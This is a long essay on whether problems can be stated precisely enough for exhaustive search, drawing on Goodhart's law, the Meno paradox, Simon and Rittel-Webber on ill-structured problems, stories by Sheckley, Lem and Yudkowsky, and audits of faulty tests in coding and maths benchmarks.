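With Student's t errors, the chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x^3. Among a million candidates, the largest error is typically around 100, while the largest true value is only about 5. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, so its true value is usually little better than that of a candidate picked at random. Searching through 100 candidates improves the winner's true value somewhat, but searching through a million loses nearly all of that improvement.

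*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023) described the general result, and Kwa and colleagues later published a proof. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields candidates of only average value. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without limit as their scores rise.

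Capping the score would rule out enormous errors. But if many candidates reach the cap, exhaustive search returns the first one it finds, whether or not it is good.

Independent errors in the score can make the search useless, but they can't make the winner worse on average than a random candidate. An omitted harm can, because it isn't independent of what the score counts. Suppose a dose of d milligrams does d units of good and d^2/20 units of harm, and the score counts only the good. If the search covers doses up to 10 milligrams, it selects 10, and the true value is 10 − 5 = 5, the best possible. If it covers doses up to 100, it selects 100, and the true value is 100 − 500 = −400. The score omits the same harm in both cases, but only the larger search includes doses above 10 milligrams, where each extra milligram does more harm than good.

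A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought independence implausible because a measure usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of people. The objection seems right for the cancer drug, because doctors compiled their lists of side effects from drugs they had already used, and most of the 10^60 molecules are nothing like those drugs.

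Chemists use docking programs to estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein. Lyu and colleagues found that as libraries of molecules grew, the top of the ranking filled with molecules that scored well because of flaws in the scoring program. After they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had an incorrect chemical form, roughly speaking a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

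In their example, one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact of this kind, so a library of a million contains 10 and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that can test only the top 100 will waste 10 tests in the first case and all 100 in the second. They suggest picking some molecules from further down the ranking, which in their simulations of large libraries cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

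Unlimited computing would remove some of these flaws, because chemists accept many of the approximations in docking only to save time. But the search would still ignore any side effect that nobody had written down.

### Problems that people can state well enough

A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* thought this too pessimistic, and saw many ways to help the world with such a machine using existing technology, such as solving protein folding and modelling plasma containment. Both problems avoid most of the doctor's difficulties. In protein folding, a candidate is a list of positions for the atoms in one protein. The score can be the energy of that arrangement, since many proteins settle into a low-energy shape, and calculating it doesn't require finding a patient among the atoms. In plasma containment, a candidate is a schedule of currents for the magnets in a fusion reactor, and the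 score can be how long the plasma stays hot and away from the walls.

The cancer problem also contains questions like these. The doctor could ask for a molecule that binds tightly to one mutated protein in the tumour and only weakly to a list of other proteins. Larger searches have helped with similar questions, even with imperfect scores. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a search of 1.7 billion molecules with one of 99 million, both against a bacterial enzyme. The larger search doubled the share of tested molecules that worked and found more potent ones. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, though the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library and call that comparison underpowered.

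Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's post conceded that the machine would solve many subproblems and speed up nearly every field, but doubted that it would solve many problems on its own. He thought people didn't yet know which characteristics of the physical systems mattered most, so they couldn't describe those systems well enough to state the major problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology.

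That seems a fair estimate for cancer as well. A perfect answer to the binding question could save chemists years of work, but they would still have to make the molecule and test it in animals and then people, partly because a patient can report a harm that nobody thought to include in the score.

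## Must one know the answer to ask the question?

A patient who reports an unforeseen side effect recognizes as bad something she could not have listed beforehand. People do this all the time, but Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from about 385 BC, raises a puzzle about it. Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught, and Socrates answers that he doesn't even know what virtue is. Meno offers several definitions. Socrates finds fault with each, then suggests they keep looking together. Meno asks (at 80d in the standard numbering) how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is, and how he would know he had found it. At 80e Socrates restates this as a dilemma: nobody can search for what he knows, since he already has it, or for what he doesn't know, since he doesn't know what to look for.

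Meno asks how to begin looking for an answer and how to recognize it. Unlimited computing removes the first difficulty, because exhaustive search can begin anywhere and try everything. It doesn't remove the second, because exhaustive search relies on a scoring program to recognize the answer. If only someone who already has the answer can recognize it, nobody can write a scoring program for a problem she hasn't solved, and the machine is useless.

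### The boy and the square

Socrates responds by questioning a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet, then sees that this gives an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and under questioning the boy works out that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight.

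Socrates suggests that the boy's soul knew the answer before birth and is now remembering it. A simpler explanation is that the boy can multiply, so he can tell that four and three are wrong without knowing the right length. A scoring program could take a length s and return −|s² − 8|, which is −8 for his first guess, four, and −1 for his second, three.

The form of the candidates also matters. The diagonal is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, which no fraction equals exactly. A machine that searched only fractions would get closer to a perfect score as its length limit rose but would never reach one. Socrates seems to have seen the difficulty, because he tells the boy to point to the right line if he would rather not give a number.

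### Polanyi's argument and Simon's reply

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the paradox to argue that scientists rely on *tacit knowledge*, which people have but can't put into words. If people could state everything they know, he reasoned, Meno would be right and nobody could search for the solution to a problem. But scientists do search, often successfully, for things they can't yet describe. A scientist with a good problem senses a pattern she can't yet specify, and the feeling of getting closer to it guides her work. If all discovery depends on such feelings, the owner of Finney's machine has a serious problem, because she can't type those feelings into it.

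The philosopher Michael Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that nobody needs tacit knowledge to escape the paradox as Polanyi put it. One premise of Polanyi's version is that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. Bradie gave a counterexample. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed with Bradie but complained that he hadn't explained how the counterexample worked or why the premise was false in general.

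Simon had already given a less formal explanation in the 1960s, using a circle. Defining a circle as the set of all points at the same distance from a given point lets someone recognize one, while instructions to hold one arm of a compass still and turn the other explain how to draw it. On Simon's account, people usually pose a problem by describing what a solution would be like, and they solve it by finding steps that lead there. Someone can therefore know what she is looking for without yet knowing how to reach it.

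To put the same point in terms of programs, suppose a searcher has a procedure that lists the candidates one by one and a test T that halts on each with a yes or a no. She can check any candidate, so she fully knows what she is looking for, but she may not have a single x for which T(x) is yes. Take a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The number 28 isn't one, because it is the sum of two primes, 5 and 23. A beginner can write the test, but nobody has found a number that passes it or proved that none exists. McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem has the same structure.

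The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty writes that we need to know what we are looking for, and also to be ignorant of it, or we wouldn't search. He calls this state "circumscribed ignorance" in a passage quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox*. A scoring program lets us define exactly what we are looking for without knowing the answer.

Simon's argument therefore defeats Polanyi's premise, but it works only if somebody can write the test, and Socrates and Meno couldn't write one for virtue. Gibbions (2000), in *Hope and Understanding*, a doctoral thesis on inquiry, distinguishes two ways of looking for what something really is. An inquirer may start from a description, such as "the cause of cancer", and look for whatever fits it, or start from a group of examples and look for the feature they share. Meno can give examples of virtue, and Socrates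 accepts them, but neither man can say what the examples have in common, so they are still looking for the test itself.

Gibbions thinks, like most commentators, that the paradox is fairly easy to resolve but that related problems are harder. Finding a test seems to be one of them. The machine could try every short program and keep one that accepts all of Meno's examples, but many programs would accept them, and somebody would have to choose between those programs.

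Polanyi also has a point about tests that people can use but can't write. A witness may pick a face out of a police line-up with confidence and yet be unable to describe it well enough for anyone else to find it. Simon's argument shows that some searches don't need this kind of knowledge. It doesn't show that none do. The witness can judge eight faces in a line-up, but she can't judge 10^60 of them, so an exhaustive search would need her test as a program. (Simon himself wrote about such "ill-structured" problems.)

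### Sheckley's Answerer

Stories about all-knowing machines and granted wishes contain at least three kinds of failure. A question may have no answer in the terms used to ask it. It may have an answer that nobody can identify. Or someone may get exactly what they asked for and not want it.

*Ask a Foolish Question* (Sheckley, 1953) is a story about questions that have no answer. A race built a machine called Answerer, which knows everything, and left it on a planet for others to consult. Its first visitor is Lek, whose people have always gathered a substance called purple and piled it into a mound. He asks what this is for, and Answerer tells him that the question has no meaning. It knows what purple is and what the mound is for, but the explanation is part of a larger one that Lek hasn't asked about.

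Eighteen creatures arrive next. They haven't travelled, because for them there are different places but no distance. They ask how things can be in other places if there is no distance, and Answerer asks them to rephrase the question. They then ask why the stars are cold. Answerer knows why but can't explain it in terms of stars or coldness. They also ask why a nineteenth creature appears whenever eighteen of them gather, but the answer belongs to a larger question they haven't asked.

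The last visitors are two humans. Lingman, an old biologist with a weak heart, asks what life is, and Answerer replies that by "life" he means part of something that it can explain only as a whole. His younger colleague Morran, a physicist, asks whether the universe is expanding, and Answerer says that "expansion" doesn't apply. Lingman compares their questions to asking why someone was born under Scorpio, which nobody could explain in terms of the zodiac because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. After hours of questioning, Lingman dies. Sheckley ends with a moral that Answerer remembers from its builders: "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer."

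The plot doesn't support so strong a claim. The visitors lack the right concepts, but someone who has the right concepts is usually still far from knowing most of the answer. A child who understands what a prime number is can ask for the millionth one (15,485,863) without knowing any of its digits.

Answerer's silence is also partly a design fault, and Sheckley admits as much. Answerer reflects that its builders should have let it try to untangle confused questions. Human experts do this routinely. An astronomer could tell Lingman's questioner that the zodiac is irrelevant and then explain where babies come from. Even as things are, the two men learn a little from the refusals, such as that death is an "anthropomorphism", and Morran is ready to leave after a few hours, with plenty of questions still to try. It never occurs to anyone to ask Answerer which question they should be asking. (A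 participant in the discussion of *Asking Precise Questions* doubted Sheckley's moral too, on the grounds that early answers can help people to state later questions.)

The philosopher Henri Bergson seriously held a similar view. Epoché Magazine (2022) quotes him as holding that a speculative problem is solved as soon as it is properly stated, because the solution then exists, even if hidden, and only has to be uncovered. For a precise question this is true in one sense, because the scoring program determines which answers are best before anyone has found them. But for someone who has to factor a 600-digit number, finding the answer is the whole difficulty. Bergson also claimed that stating a problem means inventing something, which fits cases like Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure much better.

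Unlike Answerer, a machine that accepts only scoring programs can't reject a question for resting on a wrong concept. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose one of them had asked the machine for the weight of phlogiston in 100 grams of various materials, defined as whatever best accounted for the change in weight on burning. For charcoal, the machine would have returned a figure not far below 100 grams, since charcoal leaves only a little ash. For tin, it would have returned about −27 grams, since 100 grams of tin turn into about 127 grams of oxide. These answers would have been correct even though the question rested on a wrong concept, but the negative weight would have been a strong hint of the problem, and the chemist could have acted on it.

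Another possible objection to Sheckley is that his story shows something he didn't intend. Lek, the eighteen creatures and the humans each describe the world with concepts that suit their own bodies, senses and history. The race that built Answerer must have had a body and a history too, so its concepts would be just as partial. On this view, no description of the world is privileged, and the visitors got no answers because their concepts don't translate into Answerer's, not because they asked the wrong questions.

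This objection seems a fair reply to the idea of one complete and final description. It doesn't follow that all descriptions are equally good, since some predict far more than others. The objection is also rather encouraging in practice, because if no vocabulary is privileged, people can ask about tumours and patients in their own words, as long as someone can connect those words to the model that the machine searches. Similarly, the driver who wanted a route through five towns could measure it in kilometres or minutes, and neither unit had to be fundamental to the universe.

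### Answers that nobody can pick out

*Asking Precise Questions* begins with an Asimov story that it doesn't name, probably "Jokester" (1956). A giant computer, Multivac, answers questions in ordinary language, but only a few people, known as Grand Masters, can think of questions worth asking. One of them notices that everyone who tells a joke heard it from somebody else, and asks Multivac where jokes come from. It answers that extraterrestrials planted them to study human psychology. Asked a further question, it says that humans will lose their sense of humour once they know this, and by the end of the story they have.

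The Grand Master knew almost none of the answer when he asked, but he had a sense of which of the endless possible questions would lead somewhere interesting. Multivac couldn't supply that sense, or at least nobody in the story asks it to.

Stanisław Lem imagined what happens when nobody supplies the question. In *The Cyberiad* (1965), a pirate named Pugg, who robs travellers of information instead of gold, captures two inventors. They build him a "Demon of the Second Kind", named after James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment in which a demon sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Lem's demon watches the molecules in a box of stale air, whose random motion sometimes spells out a sentence, and writes down every sentence that is true. Pugg greedily reads what a certain king had for lunch before declaring war, and the sizes of bedroom slippers on sale on a distant continent, until the paper tape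 buries him.

Unlimited computing could produce something similar for mathematics. A short program can go through every proof up to some length and print each theorem it reaches. If it printed a trillion theorems, a mathematician reading one per second would need about 32,000 years to finish. Identifying any one of them takes only 40 bits, since 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion, but she doesn't know which 40 bits to choose. If she could write a program that scored how much a theorem mattered to her, the machine would pick out the best one immediately. Pugg likewise needed a test for relevance, because Lem's demon checks only for truth.

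In Douglas Adams's 1978 radio series *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the builders of a computer called Deep Thought ask it for the answer to "Life, the Universe and Everything". After seven and a half million years, it tells them that the answer is 42 and that the trouble is they never knew what the question was. It then designs a larger computer, the Earth, to find the question, but aliens demolish the Earth five minutes before the program finishes.

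The joke works because a phrase like "life, the universe and everything" only sounds like a request. Answerer would have rejected it, whereas Deep Thought returns a number that nobody can use or check. Programmers can end up in the same position. The philosopher's chess program would still have produced moves if random numbers had stood in for "ideal goodness".

### Wishes that come true

In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), the request is clear and the result matches it. Mr White, who still owes money on his house, gets a dried paw that grants him three wishes, and he wishes for £200. The next day, machinery kills his son at work, and the firm offers the Whites £200 in compensation. About ten days later, Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again, and he doesn't specify the state of the body. Something starts knocking at the door that night, and the knocking stops when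 Mr White uses his last wish.

A family can come into £200 in many ways, and most don't involve a death. The paw in "The Monkey's Paw" grants the wish in one of the worst ways because the holy man who put the spell on it wanted to teach people that fate rules their lives. So the story is a warning about hostile wish-granters, and we can't learn much from it about machines that aren't hostile to their owners.

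In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example without the hostility. His Outcome Pump contains a small time machine and has no mind. The user assigns each possible outcome a reset probability, which is the chance that the device will send time back for another try if that outcome happens. If an outcome would normally occur with probability p and has reset probability r, its chance of being the final outcome is proportional to p × (1 − r). For example, a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails will end up tails 99 times as often as heads.

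Now suppose that the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that he is in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. Yudkowsky takes the case step by step:

1. The user holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, and the Pump finds the match.
2. He selects the rest of her body as whatever is physically joined to the part that matches.
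3. He sets the reset probability so that it falls as she gets further from the centre of the building.
4. He presses Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the centre.
5. He reaches for the Emergency Regret Button. The Pump gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which he presses it, and a burning beam falls on him before he can.

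The button was supposed to catch everything the user had forgotten to mention, but it fails if the user dies. The Pump detects only presses of the button, so it treats a dead user, who can't press it, the same as a satisfied one.

Adding conditions to the wish doesn't help him much. If he rules out outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If he asks for her to be alive, she may be badly burned. He would also rather the rescue didn't traumatize her or leave her alone on a desert island. He would give up the family dog to save her, though he'd prefer not to. Yudkowsky then asks whether he would accept the death of one convicted murderer, or two, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue.

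People have tried to write such wishes out in full. Yudkowsky quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project. The wish rules out any illness that causes pain for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year, but read literally, it still allows ten days of agony every year forever.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A person's judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it is large, and that nobody can tell in advance which of those judgements a given wish will depend on. The only safe genie is one that shares all of the user's criteria, and then the user hardly needs to say anything. In a note added in May 2024, he says that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and so about how much has to go into the machine's goal. He objects to people who read it as a claim that a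 very intelligent machine couldn't understand or predict those values. A machine might predict exactly how horrified the user will be and still blow up the building, if its goal doesn't take his horror into account.

The conclusion depends heavily on how strongly the Pump favours some outcomes over others. Suppose that, without the Pump, there is a 1 in 100 chance that firefighters rescue the mother and a 1 in 10 million chance that an explosion throws her clear of the building. The rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the user's settings favour the explosion by ten to 1 because it carries her further, the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the settings favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. The user could avoid that by setting the Pump to reset time unless she is alive and more than 50 metres away in twenty minutes,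 with no preference for greater distances. The futures that qualify would keep their usual relative likelihoods, and in most of them somebody probably carries her out. This works less well if she has no realistic chance of rescue, or if people in her position often jump and survive with terrible injuries.

Exhaustive search, by contrast, picks the outcome with the highest score, however unlikely that outcome would normally be. The essay's warning therefore applies better to a machine that maximizes a score than to an Outcome Pump used gently.

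It also matters what the machine is choosing between. The Pump chooses among everything that could physically happen. Someone at the fire with an unlimited computer and a good model of the building could instead ask which of its four staircases will stay coolest for the next five minutes, and the machine would choose only among the numbers 1 to 4. The answer might be bad if the coolest staircase is full of smoke, but the search can't blow up the building to make its answer true. Nobody has to write down the rest of human morality, because the firefighter who takes that staircase applies it herself.

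### How far the stories count as evidence

Asimov's Multivac and Sheckley's Answerer both know far more than the people who consult them, but Multivac gives a startling answer to a casual question about jokes, while Answerer gives a lifelong researcher nothing. The results differ because Asimov wanted a clever question to succeed and Sheckley wanted every question to fail, and each designed his machine accordingly.

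A story can show that a failure is conceivable, and a good one can show that it is easy to overlook, since few readers think of the gas main before it explodes. But a story can't show how often such failures happen, or that no wording would have prevented them, because the author can always invent another loophole. Sheckley's moral is about all questions, so a single counterexample, such as factoring, refutes it.

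Yudkowsky does cite one real case. Some early biologists believed that when small groups of animals competed, selection would favour groups whose members held back from breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals and ate immature females in particular. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the biologists considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. The experiment is better evidence than the burning building because the animals could have done something else. It is still only one case, and the people who chose the criterion weren't trying to rule out cannibalism. Planners and programmers, who have to state problems as part of their work and then deal with the results, have a much longer record of what goes wrong.

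## What planners and programmers found about stating problems

In 1960, President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals published a list of objectives for the United States, and federal agencies later tried to adopt a budgeting system that required them to state the outcomes they wanted. These efforts rarely succeeded, and Rittel and Webber (1973) tried to explain why in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at the University of California, Berkeley.

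Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a problem "tame" if it is clear what the task is and whether somebody has done it, as with solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. Neither is clear when the problem is where to put a freeway or how to reduce crime. They called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil.

### Poverty

Their main example of a wicked problem is poverty. Suppose a planner equates poverty with low income and then asks what causes low income. If the cause is a weak economy, she needs figures on industry and trade. If workers lack skills, she has to study the schools and find out where they are failing. Poor health or living in the wrong place might also be the cause, and each possibility requires different information. She can't collect all of it, so she collects whatever bears on the remedies she has in mind.

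Rittel and Webber concluded that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Describing one fully would require listing every conceivable solution in advance, so formulating the problem and conceiving the solution are one process. For example, anyone who counts poor mental health services among the causes of poverty has already proposed improving them.

That example proves less than they claim. "Improve mental health services" is too vague to carry out. They narrow it themselves, first to building community centres and then to training the therapists who work there, but somebody would still have to choose the training and pay for it. Similarly, a doctor who finds out which protein drives a tumour knows what kind of drug to look for, but the right molecule is still one among 10^60. The example does show that people can't always finish the specification before they start searching, because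 the facts that belong in the model depend on which candidates they are considering.

Unlimited computing would remove part of this difficulty. The planner has to guess at remedies because she can examine only a few. A machine could treat every possible policy document of up to 1,000 pages as a candidate, so nobody would have to think of the remedies in advance. (Rittel and Webber write that nobody can list all the solutions to a wicked problem, but the machine could do so in a trivial sense.) But the model would have to predict what each document would do once officials and claimants had read it. It would need to cover the economy, the schools, the clinics and everything else the planner had hoped to leave out.

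An optimization model needs a set of allowed solutions, constraints and a measure of performance, which is roughly what a specification contains. Rittel and Webber call setting these up "the wicked part of the problem", and think it very likely matters more than the search that follows. If they are right, Finney's infinitely fast computer would do only the search, which is the less important part of a planner's job.

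### When to stop, and how to tell

A chess player knows when she has forced checkmate, but a planner can always look for a better plan. Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems therefore have no stopping rule, and that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. An exhaustive search does stop, once it has checked every option on its list. But somebody has to decide when the model is complete before the search can start, and there is no rule for how many causes, neighbourhoods or years it should cover.

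They also say that a wicked problem has no ultimate test, because the consequences of a plan keep spreading for as long as anyone follows them. Suppose a freeway brings a city a net benefit of $5 million a year for 20 years and then, as traffic and pollution build up, does net harm of $8 million a year for another 40. The total is +$100 million after 20 years and −$220 million after 60. Economists usually discount later years, which means counting them for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the 60-year total is about +$11 million, but at 3% it is about −$28 million. The machine can calculate all four figures instantly, but somebody still has to choose the period and the discount rate, and residents beside the freeway may choose differently from drivers.

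A good enough model would settle some arguments that planners can't settle now. In another of their examples, a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests go up, but offences also rise, slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters of the policy say that crime would have risen even faster without the extra officers, but nobody can check this in a real city. The machine could simulate the same years without the extra officers, but it couldn't determine whether a slower rise counts as success.

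In their 1973 planning paper, Rittel and Webber list some odd ways to reduce street crime, such as giving free loot to would-be thieves or repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes, to show how open the options are. Repealing the criminal law would get a nearly perfect score in an exhaustive search for the policy that minimizes recorded offences, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

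### The architect and the furnace

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) took a more hopeful view of much the same difficulty. An *ill-structured problem* lacks a definite test for solutions or a definite set of candidates when work on it begins. Simon argued that no real boundary separates such problems from well-structured ones, and that computers wouldn't need a new kind of method for them.

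Simon listed six features of a well-structured problem, starting with a definite test for proposed solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The last is that all of this takes only a practicable amount of computing, which rules out even chess. The "best move" has an exact definition, but the programs of 1973 couldn't calculate it and used a rough estimate of the strength of each position. Simon thought that definite structure is largely an illusion, which arises when people confuse an ideal problem given to a solver of unlimited power with the actual problem facing a limited one. On Finney's machine, chess would be well structured, but designing a house still wouldn't be.

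Simon's architect begins with a family size or a number of rooms, and a budget, which he multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. He has no test for a good house and no list of possible designs, since people have built with plexiglass, camel hides and ice. He makes progress by dividing the job into parts. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs a roof and utilities, among other things, and the utilities include heating.

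When the architect works on the heating, he remembers or looks up what it has to do. In Simon's example, it must keep the house at 70°F when the temperature outside is −5°F, a difference of 75 degrees. Suppose the outer surface of the house covers 3,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference. The house loses 0.1 × 3,000 × 75 = 22,500 BTU an hour. "Which is the cheapest furnace that supplies at least 22,500 BTU an hour?" is a precise question that anyone can answer from a catalogue. Each part of the job is well structured while the architect works on it, even though the job as a whole never was.

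Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords described the desired speed, armour and guns in general terms. Specialists then worked out the propulsion, torpedoes and other parts, and round-table conferences dealt with the conflicts between them. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details.

The parts of a design don't always fit together. An architect may satisfy a requirement early on, then forget about it and break it later. Simon also observed that designing the facade before the floor plan leads to a different kind of house. This suggests that the order of work helps determine what the architect will accept as a good house. If so, the client's wishes and the architect's knowledge don't already contain a scoring program that someone could write down for an unlimited computer to run.

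According to Simon, the architect works in parts because a solver that takes one step at a time can't use everything in its memory at once. A machine with unlimited computing wouldn't have that limit, and could check every possible design against every requirement the architect knows. But somebody would first have to get those requirements from the architect, who remembers many of them only when a half-finished design reminds him.

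### What the two papers still dispute

The two papers agree on a lot. Simon wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized. He accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it, but he denied that structuring is all of the effort. If it were, he argued, people given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, since they could reuse its structure for the rest.

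They disagree about whether solving a series of well-structured parts can solve the whole problem. An architect's client can look at the plans and accept the house. Rittel and Webber say a city has no such client, because commuters and people whose homes are in the way are equally entitled to judge a new freeway, and nobody has the power to decide how it should be judged.

They also distrust small steps. Computerizing an office, for example, may cut its costs, but it can also make the existing procedures harder to replace because they now work better. They hold that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so a city that copied San Francisco's subway might find that its commuters behave differently.

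The claim about uniqueness seems overstated, since engineers building the hundredth subway probably know more than those who built the first. The argument about clients is much stronger, and more computing wouldn't answer it. If each group of residents wrote its own scoring program, the machine would return the best plan for each group, and the city would still have to pick one. Neither paper reports an experiment, and both use examples that suit their arguments. Simon mostly chose design work, which ends when somebody accepts a design, and Rittel and Webber chose politics.

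### Deciding precisely what to build

Software is a good test of these claims because a program has to do something definite in every case, even cases nobody anticipated.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hardest single part of building a software system is deciding precisely what to build. He divided the difficulties of programming into essential ones, which come from the complicated set of ideas that makes up the program, and accidental ones, which come from expressing those ideas in a particular language on a particular machine. He argued that removing all the accidental difficulties can't make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties take up more than nine-tenths of the effort.

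The same arithmetic applies to unlimited computing. If writing the specification is a third of the work on a project and the machine does everything else, people still have to do that third, however fast the machine is. Brooks thought that even a tenfold increase in computer speed would leave programmers spending most of their day thinking.

According to Brooks, the client usually doesn't know what he wants in enough detail, and can't know until he has tried some version of it. Brooks therefore recommended building prototypes and adding features gradually. He allowed exceptions, such as sorting and solving certain differential equations, where a few parameters describe the whole problem. The five-town route problem would be another.

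Brooks based his essay on experience rather than measurements. The difficulties he calls essential include designing and testing the program as well as deciding what it is for, and an unlimited computer could do much of the designing once somebody had written the tests. So his essay is good evidence that specification is hard, but it doesn't show how much of the work would remain for people if they had such a computer.

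Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, objected to the hope that people could avoid this work by instructing computers in ordinary language. In a 1978 note, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, he argued that the strictness of formal languages is an advantage, because a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in a native language. For example, a shop manager might ask a computer to email "customers who bought a kettle and a toaster or complained". Someone who bought only a lamp and complained should get the email on one reading but not the other. In a formal language, the manager would have to choose a reading or a fixed rule would settle it, but in English she may not notice the ambiguity.

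Dijkstra also predicted that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Language models now turn requests in plain English into working programs, and can even draft specifications, so he was too pessimistic about how much a machine could do with an informal request. He may still have been right about how much such a request leaves out. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, provide some evidence because many of them pair a request in English with an exact test.

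### Tests that specialists had already checked

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from bugs and missing features that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one independently. OpenAI kept 500 and released them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

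Many faults survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, each examined by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which appeared nowhere in the report, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks the tests covered features that weren't in the report. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.

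The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which the auditors chose because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain many of them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

The selection also misses tests with the opposite fault, which are so loose that a wrong program can pass them. Because o3 would probably have passed such a test consistently, the task would not have entered the sample.

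Some models passed tests that a correct solution would normally fail. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data about a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of these (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers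 judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any broken tasks among the other 445 would raise the figure.

This audit did find loose tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the review with agents gave 4.1%, the widest gap between the two reviews in any category. The scores also suggest that broken tests don't always stop a model from passing. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. Even if all of those were among the 200 tasks that the researchers and their agents judged to be broken, that model would still have passed about 56 of the 200.

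OpenAI gives a plausible reason for the faults. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and a test only had to confirm one particular change. Nobody wrote it to recognize every correct solution. The audits therefore show what happens when people reuse thousands of tests for a new purpose, and a team that wrote a single test with great care might do much better. (OpenAI also has an interest in the results, since these benchmarks rate its own models.)

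Such mistakes occur even in mathematics, where they might seem easiest to avoid. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, usually by comparing them with a stored answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), who made it at the research organization Epoch AI, reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but that second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about 1 in 20.

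In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The 42% covers the whole collection, so it doesn't have the selection effect found in the February audit of SWE-bench Verified.

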